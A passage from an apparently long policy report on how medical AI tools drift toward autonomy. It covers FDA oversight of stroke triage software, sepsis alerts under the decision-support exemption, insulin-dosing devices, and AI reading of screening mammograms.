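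Some developers now want to find LVOs on plain CT, which hospitals often perform before an angiogram. *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews such tools as a possible early signal for a human to act on. It notes that doctors outside specialist centres struggle to see an LVO on plain CT. A doctor who can't see the blockage can't properly check the software's answer from the same image, and needs an angiogram or a specialist's opinion.

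### What the response changed

The FDA responded by reminding users of the software's labelled purpose and working with makers on the information they provided. Clinicians may still use a product outside its labelled purpose, as BioWorld noted in its report on the letter, so their misuse did not require any maker to file a new submission.

At least two products went back to the FDA that year. The FDA (2022) received a filing for Rapid LVO three weeks after the letter and cleared it on 31 May. The new indications name the carotid and M1 arteries, where the old ones said only "Large Vessel Occlusion", and the Innolitics copy of the filing includes a caution against using the software for diagnostic decisions. Viz LVO followed in October. According to Innolitics' *K223042* (2022), the algorithm was unchanged, but the indications now named the arteries and the phone app displayed the software's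 limitations. The timing and the letter's advice about arteries suggest that the FDA's concerns prompted both filings, although Viz.ai said only that its filing was meant to provide more information about the regions analysed.

These changes were useful because a specialist is more likely to see a warning in the app than in a manual, and naming the arteries removed an ambiguity. But both products' indications had already ruled out diagnostic use before the letter. The FDA had relied on labelling to prevent this misuse in 2018, and when that appeared not to have worked, the remedy was to add more labelling. Viz.ai's supporting tests showed that the new text appeared on the screen as intended, but did not examine whether specialists read it or opened the full images more often afterwards.

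The FDA has not cleared these products as diagnostic devices. Later clearances for LVO tools from Brainomix, Methinks, Aidoc and RapidAI are all for triage and notification. Stroke software already had a route to clearance for diagnosis. RapidAI had used it for Rapid ASPECTS, which scores early signs of brain damage on plain CT, as AuntMinnie's *RapidAI gets FDA clearance for stroke imaging AI* reported. To sell an LVO tool for diagnosis, a maker would need a new submission with evidence to support that use. It may see little reason to make one if hospitals are already buying the triage version.

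Outside the FDA's documents, it is easy to confuse triage with diagnosis. When Methinks won clearance, Practical Neurology's *FDA Clears AI Software Tool for Automated Detection of LVOs* (2025) described the product as software that "detects" blockages. This fairly describes what the algorithm does, but a reader could miss that the FDA had cleared it only to alert a physician.

The FDA has at least kept its review of new triage products. In April 2026 it rejected a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology software, including triage tools, from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The petition argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that affected safety. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA replied that nobody may notice an error in the software's output until after it has led to a misdiagnosis.

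That review still focuses on the product. Rapid VO's clearance includes a PCCP that lets the maker retrain the algorithm on more data and add new scanners. The maker must compare each new version's sensitivity and specificity with those measured in 2026, but that comparison would not show whether specialists still open the full images.

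## Sepsis alerts and the exemption for decision support

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection and a major cause of death in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that repeatedly scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. These tools spread to hundreds of hospitals before the FDA had authorised any AI product of this kind. The FDA says sepsis alerts fall outside the exemption for decision support that clinicians can check for themselves, but hospitals still use alerts that the agency has not reviewed.

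### The four criteria

The exemption dates from 2016, when Congress removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption. A software function has to meet all four of the exemption's criteria to qualify.

| | What the law requires | A sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Depends on its data: hourly heart rates count as a pattern |
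| 2 | It displays or analyses medical information, such as a lab result in a patient's record | Passes if it uses ordinary entries in the record |
| 3 | It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional | Fails: the alert is a specific output or directive |
| 4 | It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend them to "rely primarily" on it | Fails: there is too little time to review |

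The fourth criterion matters most for autonomy drift. The FDA recommends that makers meet it by stating who should use the software and for which patients, listing the data it needs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should also show what is known and unknown about each patient. In one of the FDA's examples, the software ranks chemotherapy drugs and gives the doctor the full reports of the studies behind the ranking. In another, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion because the doctor can't tell which variables influenced the suggestions.

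Some tools similar to the hypothetical potassium tool could be exempt. One example in FDA (2026) is software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and recommends several intravenous fluids for a clinician to consider. If the potassium tool had offered several options, showed the reasons for them and left the doctor time to weigh them, it might never have needed FDA review.

### The revision of January 2026

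The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026. Software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment still fails the third criterion, but the agency now says it will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy covers, for example, a program that recommends a single antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It also covers a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. The programs it covers are still legally devices, so the FDA could start enforcing the requirements again without a new statute.

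The revision also moved two considerations, the level of automation and time pressure, from the third criterion to the fourth. The FDA reasons that people rely more on automated suggestions in an emergency because they have no time to consider anything else. On 29 January the agency reissued the guidance to delete leftover wording about time-critical decisions from its discussion of the third criterion.

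Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without review. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* argues that removing the two considerations from the third criterion widens the exemption. The National Law Review notes that the FDA had defended some of its stricter positions only a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against them. By contrast, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) finds that much of the document reframes existing interpretations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach to time-critical software "remains the same".

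Covington's reading is more convincing for sepsis alerts. Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, so it matters little which one an urgent alert fails, and the FDA still lists sepsis alerts among its examples of devices. But as Covington also notes, the agency has not defined "time critical", so makers of slower warnings could still argue that their software is exempt.

The policy on single recommendations loosens the rules and can leave clinicians with less to do. A doctor choosing from three antibiotics has to make at least a small decision, but can simply accept a single recommendation. In the policy's defence, padding a list with unsuitable drugs to satisfy a regulator helps nobody. The policy's effect depends heavily on who decides that only one option is appropriate, and the National Law Review observes that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge this.

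### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test by people other than the maker. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a patient who set off an alert had a 12 per cent chance of sepsis during the rest of the stay. Even if staff responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case.

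Other tests of the first version gave very different results. A common measure of such models is the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

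Epic released a second version in November 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. But with the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. At Michigan's rates, out of 1,000 patients the model would correctly flag about 25, wrongly flag about 163 and miss 16.

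According to Epic, 731 hospitals used the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the first. Epic released both before 2024, when the FDA first authorised an AI sepsis tool. The maker of an FDA-cleared product would have had to at least work through the agency's questions about modified software before changing it so much.

Wong and colleagues also raise a problem that makes deference hard to detect. Their definition of sepsis depended partly on whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, the case may count as sepsis and the model will look correct. Doctors who follow alerts uncritically could therefore raise the model's measured accuracy. The researchers think the effect was small here because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels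 and all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version. That reasoning would not apply to a hospital introducing its first sepsis model.

### From alert to order

A sepsis alert by itself only informs staff, but a hospital can adopt a protocol that requires them to take specific steps when the alert fires.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that a sepsis alert flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure in an emergency department where Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and warned that her failing kidneys might not cope with the fluid, which could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told Hart to go ahead because of the alert. Hart refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise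 her blood pressure instead. The hospital would not comment on the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

The software in this story only showed a flag. But once the charge nurse had treated the protocol as an order, the patient would have received the fluids unless somebody objected. Together, the alert and the protocol worked much like a system that acts under supervision, without the maker changing any code.

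Some hospitals make it harder to override an alert than to follow it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises a 2023 Wall Street Journal report about Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center. Beebe was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukaemia into account. Hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override. Under such a rule, the override rate might be low only because disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing, even if nurses think carefully about every alert.

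There are serious arguments for these rules. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4 per cent increase in mortality. Nurses can be wrong too, and requiring a doctor's approval to dismiss a warning gives the patient a second opinion. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the protocol requires. An unnecessary blood test does little harm, but a large volume of fluid can be dangerous for a patient with kidney failure. A hospital could reasonably require the test after every alert and leave the fluids to a clinician's judgement.

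Requiring staff to assess every alert can also take time away from other patients. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, but hospital policy still required bedside staff to evaluate each one, which took them away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests its systems rigorously and that care teams still make the decisions. These are individual nurses' accounts, so they can't show how common such rules are.

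Making alerts more automatic appears to have helped at RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey. The group uses Epic's Deterioration Index, which estimates the risk that a patient will decline sharply. When a score reaches the highest category, the system texts the hospital's rapid response team. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* reports that the group chose this over alerting the patient's own doctor or nurse, to reduce their workload and avoid delays. The group first checked how often the alerts fired and for whom, adjusted them, and ran a pilot.

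Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports a later study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 of the group's hospitals. The share of stays in which the response team was called out rose from 25.3 to 37.5 per cent, and deaths fell from 23.1 to 18.6 per cent. The researchers credited staff training and greater awareness as well as the alerts, so the figures don't show how much automatic paging contributed.

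At RWJBarnabas, the call to the team is automatic rather than left to the ward nurse, but the team still examines the patient before deciding on treatment. In Hart's hospital, the alert led straight to an instruction to treat.

### Sepsis software that the FDA has authorised

In 2024, the FDA authorised its first AI sepsis tool, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo route. MedTech Dive noted at the time that hospitals were already using sepsis tools without FDA review. Sepsis ImmunoScore calculates a risk score from up to 22 measurements. Under the FDA's description of the device type, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, such a device must not be the sole factor in assessing whether a patient has sepsis.

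In April 2026 the FDA cleared a second product, from Bayesian Health, with ImmunoScore as its predicate. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) reports that, on 7,732 hospital visits, the software flagged 79.4 per cent of those with sepsis and left 89.5 per cent of the others unflagged. Of the individual flags, 11.7 per cent were correct, close to the 12 per cent for Epic's first model, although the two studies counted alerts differently. Sepsis is uncommon even among hospital patients, so a fairly accurate model will still produce many false alarms, whether or not the FDA has cleared it.

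The two authorised products differ in how much human judgement comes before the software's output. ImmunoScore is for patients whose clinician already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. Bayesian's software monitors every adult from arrival in the emergency department or admission, so it can flag possible sepsis before a clinician suspects it. This makes it more autonomous, but Bayesian had to present evidence from the wider group of patients before it could sell the product for that use.

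Authorisation also gives the public a record of the intended use and test results, and it subjects the maker to the rules on modifying devices and reporting injuries. It does not control what a hospital does when Bayesian's flag appears. The labelling warns against using the flag as the "sole basis" for deciding that a patient has sepsis, but a hospital could still write a protocol that starts fluids whenever it appears. The FDA's experience with stroke software gives reason to doubt that the warning will prevent this.

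### Intended review and actual review

A critic of the exemption could argue as follows:

1. Whether software is exempt depends on what its maker intends, rather than on what clinicians do with it.
2. Clinicians can stop reviewing its output without any change in the maker's intent.
3. When they stop, nobody has to bring the software to the FDA.

So software can remain exempt after the review that justified the exemption has ended.

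The statute's wording supports the claim about intent. All four criteria concern what the software is "intended" for, and the fourth requires only that the maker intend to enable review. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can review the output in practice. Developers may find a badly designed screen this way, but they can't foresee a staff target that a hospital sets two years later.

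There is also good evidence, including the experiments on automation bias, that real review can weaken. Explanations help only if clinicians understand them. According to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, staff using one sepsis system did not know why it flagged patients and invented explanations. One nurse thought it searched records for keywords, and one doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. The hospital's team then changed its training. In the American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, an adviser to the association describes a system that showed which factors had set off each alert. Clinicians using it were much more likely than those in earlier studies to respond to alerts and to decide for themselves whether the patient had sepsis. Good design can therefore keep review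 going, but the exemption doesn't require anyone to check that clinicians are still reviewing the alerts.

Nobody has to return to the FDA while the exemption holds, but the statute lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services end it for a software function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must first give notice and take comments. The makers of exempt software don't have to supply the evidence that such an order would need, because the duties to report injuries apply to devices. The order would also apply to the software function, while the problem may lie in one hospital's protocol.

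The argument therefore mostly holds, but sepsis alerts are an awkward example of it. On the FDA's reading, they never qualified for the exemption, so they can't have wrongly kept it, and the problem is enforcement. The program that recommends a single antibiotic would be a better example. It could reach hospitals without review because its maker expects a doctor to consider the advice, and a hospital could then make its recommendation the default order. If doctors stopped reading the recommendation, neither the maker nor the hospital would have to tell the FDA.

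### Whether hospitals can fill the gap

Defenders of the exemption can reply that hospitals and professional duty already govern how clinicians use software. A doctor who follows bad advice from a textbook is responsible for the result, and the FDA does not review textbooks. Hospitals also know their own patients and staff, and some oversee software well. RWJBarnabas tested its alerts before introducing them widely. UC Davis Health tested a wearable monitor for about a year and rejected it because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitors. Stanford and Mount Sinai have brought development in-house, partly so they can test vendors' tools themselves.

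Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of American hospitals by Nong and colleagues as evidence that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally. Testing accuracy is also not enough. A hospital could measure its model's false alarms every month and never ask how long nurses spend on an alert or whether they feel free to reject it.

Professional duty protects patients only when clinicians have the authority to act on their judgement. The FDA counts registered nurses among the professionals who should be able to review a recommendation independently. A nurse who needs a doctor's permission to override an alert can review it but can't act on the conclusion. The software may then meet the fourth criterion even though the hospital's rule defeats the purpose of independent review.

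Hospitals also have reasons not to question whether their software is legal. No FDA-authorised AI for sepsis was available until 2024, and switching off existing alerts might have delayed treatment for some patients. In *Bridging the gap*, Corso, Kim and colleagues write that health systems know some of their decision support software falls under FDA oversight, but that existing practice continues because the rules are unclear and enforcement is light. They propose that the public be able to see which decision support software is in use, and that the FDA and industry hold structured talks about it.

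## Insulin dosing: from advice to automatic delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin over many years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, while too much can cause a seizure, unconsciousness or death within hours. Since about 2015, devices have gone from showing patients their blood sugar to setting insulin doses. The FDA has reviewed each step that a maker took, but patients twice took a step before the FDA had reviewed it.

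### Dosing from a monitor before the FDA allowed it

A finger-prick test measures the glucose in a drop of blood at one moment. A continuous glucose monitor uses a thin wire under the skin to estimate blood glucose from the fluid around the cells. The Dexcom G5, approved in August 2015, sent a reading to a phone or receiver every five minutes, with an arrow showing how fast glucose was rising or falling, and sounded an alarm when glucose ran low. The FDA had approved it only to supplement finger-prick tests, so patients were supposed to confirm a reading with a finger prick before drinking orange juice to raise their glucose or injecting insulin to lower it.

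Many patients skipped this step. Dexcom's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring System Advisory Committee Briefing Materials* (2016) describes a randomised trial in which people given a monitor cut their daily finger-pricks from 5.1 to 3.6, although they had been trained to base decisions on blood tests. The comparison group went from 5.1 to 4.6. Fewer tests don't prove that patients were dosing from the monitor, but Dexcom acknowledged that such off-label use was "not uncommon".

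This was autonomy drift that began with users. Patients stopped using finger-prick tests as an independent check on the monitor, though the device and its settings had not changed. They still chose their own doses, so dosing was not automatic, but a wrong reading could now lead directly to a wrong dose.

Dexcom could not teach these patients to dose safely, because that would have meant promoting an unapproved use. Its training materials therefore didn't explain when a reading was unsafe to act on, for instance after the patient had taken acetaminophen (paracetamol), which could make readings falsely high.

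Unlike the makers of stroke triage software, the company also had a commercial reason to seek a new review. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, did not cover the monitor because patients had to confirm its readings with another device.

### The 2016 panel

In September 2015 Dexcom applied to let patients dose from the reading alone. The hardware and software would stay the same, but the intended use would change, so the company needed a supplement to its PMA. The FDA put the question to a panel of outside advisers on 21 July 2016.

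The average difference between monitor readings and laboratory values had fallen from 26 per cent for Dexcom's 2006 monitor to 9 per cent for the G5, compared with 5 to 9 per cent for typical finger-prick meters. FDA staff called the G5 "close to, but not as good as" those meters, according to Managed Care. But when glucose was dangerously low, between 40 and 60 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), only 54 per cent of the G5's readings in children were close to the true value, compared with 89 per cent in adults, according to *Dexcom G5 Mobile Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*, the FDA's presentation to the panel (Mullally, 2016).

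Dexcom and the FDA agreed that the company would run computer simulations instead of a new clinical trial, because severe low blood sugar is so rare that a trial would have had to be very large to detect a difference. The larger simulation used a model of how the body handles food and insulin, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova. Dexcom combined 200 virtual bodies with 100 patterns of behaviour, such as meal times and alarm settings, to make 20,000 virtual patients. It then made another 20,000 who had trouble sensing when their blood sugar was low. The simulation compared two weeks of dosing based on meter readings with two weeks of dosing based on the monitor's readings.

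The monitor did somewhat better than the meter. According to Dexcom's slides for the panel (2016), adults who had trouble sensing low blood sugar fell below 50 mg/dL 0.95 times a week with the monitor and 1.58 times with the meter. In the group with mixed awareness levels, the figures were 0.46 and 0.57. In a separate simulation of a single meal for 50,000 virtual patients, three habits made the monitor riskier than the meter: setting the low alarm too low, adjusting the dose too much in response to the trend arrow, and calibrating the sensor less than once a day.

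These virtual patients were more attentive than real ones. In the two-week simulation, they responded to every alarm without delay, and the single-meal simulation assumed that any timely alarm prevented low blood sugar. Mullally pointed out that one of the benefits, less time below 70 mg/dL, depended on alarms that users could choose not to set. The simulations reasonably tested how sensor errors would affect a careful patient, but they couldn't show how often real patients would sleep through or ignore an alarm.

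Dexcom also tested how 49 people responded to scenarios, such as a reading with no arrow, in which they should have used a finger-prick. The 40 trained users made one mistake in total. The nine untrained users made four, all by people who already dosed from the monitor off-label. The numbers are tiny, but they support Dexcom's argument that the old label left people to dose without instruction. Mullally also reported automation bias in patients rather than doctors: some participants said they would ignore symptoms of low blood sugar and go back to sleep if they woke with them and the monitor did not confirm them.

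The panel voted 8–2 that the new use was safe, 9–1 that it was effective and 8–2 that its benefits outweighed its risks. FDA's *Brief Summary of the Clinical Chemistry and Clinical Toxicology Devices Panel Meeting* (2016) records that most members found the simulations, accuracy studies, user tests and market experience adequate taken together. The panel saw no need to make training compulsory and relied on the labelling and training materials instead.

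The FDA approved the change on 20 December 2016 for patients aged two and over, who still needed two finger-pricks a day to calibrate the sensor, according to the American College of Physicians' *Continuous glucose monitoring system approved to direct therapy* (2017). Patients were already dosing from the monitor, and Dexcom could now teach them to do it properly. In its approval order, the FDA also required Dexcom to follow the approval with a controlled clinical study of patients who dosed this way. Nearly three years later, Dexcom was still revising the study's protocol (FDA record *P120005 S083*).

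### From a recommendation to a dose

An insulin pump delivers a slow background flow all day and larger doses at meals. Early automatic systems adjusted only the background flow. Medtronic's MiniMed 630G reduces or stops it when glucose falls to a set threshold. If the software does this by mistake, the patient gets too little insulin for a while, which is usually less urgent than an overdose. The MiniMed 670G, which the FDA first approved in September 2016, can also raise the flow, so an error can deliver too much insulin. Engineers call it a hybrid closed loop because the software controls the background flow while the patient still enters meals into the pump.

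The FDA now has separate device types for several of these functions.

| What the software does | Example | FDA review |
|---|---|---|
| Displays past glucose data, with no treatment advice | Reporting software for a monitor | Class I, exempt from 510(k) |
| Recommends a change in insulin | Dexcom Smart Basal, cleared in November 2025 | Class II, 510(k) |
| Reduces or stops insulin at a threshold | MiniMed 630G | PMA |
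| Calculates doses and commands a pump | Tandem's Control-IQ | Class II; De Novo for the first, then 510(k) |

Medtronic's early systems went through PMA as complete packages. The FDA later created class II types for the separate parts, so that one company's monitor could work with another's pump. Each type has "special controls", requirements that every device of that type must meet.

Monitors came first, in March 2018, with the Dexcom G6. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets numerical pass marks for the clinical study in adults:

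| Monitor's reading | Close to the blood value | Not wildly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 85% within 15 mg/dL | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |

Makers must show with 95 per cent confidence that the true share of accurate readings exceeds each required minimum, so a small study with results just above the minimum is not enough. Across the whole range, more than 87 per cent of readings must fall within 20 per cent of the blood value. The monitor must never read below 70 when the true value is above 180, or above 180 when the true value is below 70, because an error that large could lead to the opposite of the right treatment. Makers must also show similar accuracy in children or justify leaving them out. The G5's results for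 children with low glucose would probably have made that requirement hard to meet.

Pumps followed in February 2019. Innolitics' *QFG · Alternate Controller Enabled Insulin Infusion Pump* reproduces the definition, which requires the pump to communicate securely with external software so that it can receive, carry out and confirm the software's commands.

In December 2019 the FDA created a device type for dosing algorithms, starting with Control-IQ. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires clinical data from realistic use, a study of whether users can operate the algorithm safely, and a training plan, but it sets no numerical pass mark. Treatment must stay safe if the connection fails. Unless the FDA agrees otherwise, the algorithm can take readings only from a monitor that meets the 2018 standard and send commands only to a pump of the 2019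 type. The FDA can also require the maker to collect data after launch to look for rare harms.

The algorithm must log its commands, malfunctions and alarms, including whether anyone acknowledged each alarm. A maker could use the log to see whether users had stopped responding to alarms, although the rule requires it for tracing faults between devices.

The FDA put the G5, which only informed patients, in its highest-risk class, but it now puts software that delivers insulin in the middle class. It justifies the lower classification by saying that it now understands the risks well enough to write specific requirements for controlling them. A maker that changes one of these products must still apply the general test for modified devices.

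### Patients who built their own systems

Some patients automated their insulin dosing before they could buy a product that did it. In 2015 Dana Lewis, Scott Leibrand and Ben West published the design of OpenAPS, in which a small computer reads a glucose monitor, calculates a dose and sends it to a pump. Loop, an iPhone app, works similarly. At first, both depended on older pumps with a security weakness that let outside devices control them by radio.

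The FDA had authorised those monitors and pumps, but not the software that joined them. An algorithm now controlled a pump designed for its wearer to control, although the pump's maker had not changed it. Volunteers shared the code and patients assembled the systems themselves, so there was no manufacturer in the usual sense to seek a review of the whole system.

On 17 May 2019 the FDA warned patients and clinicians against using unauthorised diabetes devices. It had received a report of a patient who needed medical treatment for an insulin overdose after using an unauthorised automatic dosing system with an unauthorised app that interpreted a sensor's signal. One report shows that such an accident can happen, but not whether home-built systems caused more overdoses than patients' own dosing decisions.

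In January 2023 the FDA cleared the app Tidepool Loop under the 2019 rules for dosing algorithms. Tidepool, a non-profit, had developed the app from Loop and supported its application with data from people already using Loop. The clearance did not cover the versions of Loop that patients had built.

Unlike the doctors in earlier sections who had stopped reading a screen, these patients had deliberately handed a task to software, often after studying how it worked, and they bore the risk themselves. That makes their choice easier to defend, but it doesn't make the software safer for less expert users. This is a good reason for a formal review before a company offers it to everyone.

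### UpDoc

UpDoc is software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin at home. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281). According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets, the rules for adjusting the dose, and what should happen if glucose goes too high or too low. Patients report their readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, or connect a meter or monitor. The software then calculates a dose under the clinician's rules and gives the patient the dose to inject.

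The company says the product uses a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) to talk with patients. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, so the language model does not choose the dose.

It is less clear what the FDA reviewed, because its summary lists a "Conversation Service" but does not mention a language model. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 UpDoc announced what the company called the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. But after the FDA published its discussion paper on generative AI that August, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. That is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's announcement.

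A fixed protocol can still give a wrong dose if the software takes a wrong number from the conversation. If a patient says "one hundred and twenty" and the software records 220, it would apply the clinician's rules exactly and could recommend too much insulin. The FDA's summary describes software testing and studies of whether people could use the product safely, but no clinical study.

The clinician supervises the plan and can follow the patient's results on a web portal, but doesn't approve each dose. The patient can refuse an instruction but may not know enough to recognise a bad one. According to Innolitics, this is part of why the FDA's discussion paper treats advice on adjusting background insulin as high risk. The summary sets no minimum for how often the clinician must check the portal, so supervision could lapse while the product worked as cleared.

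UpDoc's PCCP lets the company add functions without a new submission, including calculations for mealtime insulin and a higher limit on the maximum dose a clinician can set. The company can't change the dosing logic or the core clinical decisions. Even so, the same clinician could supervise more kinds of doses without checking the portal more often.

### Why the FDA could review each step

The outcome of insulin software is easy to measure. A glucose monitor's reading can be compared with a blood test taken at the same moment, and a bad dose usually shows up in the patient's glucose within hours. These measurements allowed the FDA to write numerical standards. Outcomes are harder to measure for sepsis alerts, which can influence who counts as having sepsis, and for stroke software, whose misses can go unnoticed. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for care may never learn what happened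 to the patient.

Regulators also treat software that controls an insulin pump as a different device type from software that recommends a dose, and a company needs clearance for pump control before selling it. Utah has tried to create comparable stages by rule in its trial of prescription renewals without a doctor.

That boundary does not help when people stop checking a device that only gives advice. Patients who stopped confirming the G5's readings never crossed it, and neither would a clinician who stopped looking at UpDoc's portal. The FDA reviewed the G5 again because Dexcom wanted a wider market and needed the agency's permission to teach patients to skip confirmation, which was already common.

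The potassium tool also has a measurable outcome, since a blood test shows whether a dose was right. But its maker built both dose recommendation and automatic delivery into one product, so a hospital can switch to automatic delivery without buying anything new.

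## Breast screening: from second opinion to replacing a reader

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). If either sees something suspicious, a consensus meeting usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. European guidelines recommend two readers to catch more cancers, but according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries have too few experienced breast radiologists for this.

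A programme can let software replace a reader and still have a person look at every scan only if it starts with two readers.

### One score, several uses

Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of cancer and can mark suspicious spots. A clinic can use the score in several ways.

| Use of the score | Who reads a low-scoring scan | Human readings per 10,000 women |
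|---|---|---|
| Assist both readers | Two radiologists | 20,000 |
| Decide how many people read the scan | One radiologist | About 11,500 |
| Replace the second reader for every scan | One radiologist | 10,000 |
| Clear normal-looking scans alone | Nobody | About 8,700 |

The second figure comes from a Swedish trial and the last from a calculation in a German study, both described below. None of the figures includes consensus meetings.

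In the second row, a person still decides whether the woman might have cancer. But the software also determines that one reader is enough, which is an autonomous action because nobody checks this output before it takes effect.

Transpara's authorised uses differ between Europe and the United States. In Europe, where a medical device needs a CE mark to be sold, ScreenPoint Medical (2025) quotes Transpara's certified purpose as including use as an independent second reader. Where double reading is practised, users may choose it as "a (partial) replacement of the second reader". In the United States, the FDA cleared version 1.7.0 in June 2021 as a "concurrent reading aid", according to Innolitics. The FDA kept that purpose when it cleared version 2.1.0 in November 2024, with a warning that the software is not meant to replace a physician's own review.

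An American clinic that left low-scoring scans unread would therefore be using Transpara outside its cleared purpose. ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* describes two ways AI could reduce work where each scan has only one reader. It could make reading quicker, or it could reduce the number of scans that need a human reader at all. The current clearance allows only the first. The FDA has also cleared software that moves suspicious scans up the reading list, as the stroke triage products do. One example is Saige-Q, described in AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI mammo triage software*.

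### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested the second use in the table. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Sixteen radiologists read the scans, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read.

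In the AI group, one radiologist read each scan that scored from 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start, but were told to turn on the software's marks only after reading the images themselves, and to recall women with the very highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. When the software failed to analyse a scan, which happened 342 times, the scan went to ordinary double reading. A missing result therefore led to more human checking, whereas a specialist waiting for a stroke alert could wrongly take a missing result to mean that the software had found no stroke.

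The first five rows below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the last two from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
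| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 per cent more cancers per woman screened and did 44 per cent fewer readings. But finding more cancers does not always help patients. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some cancers of this kind would never cause harm.

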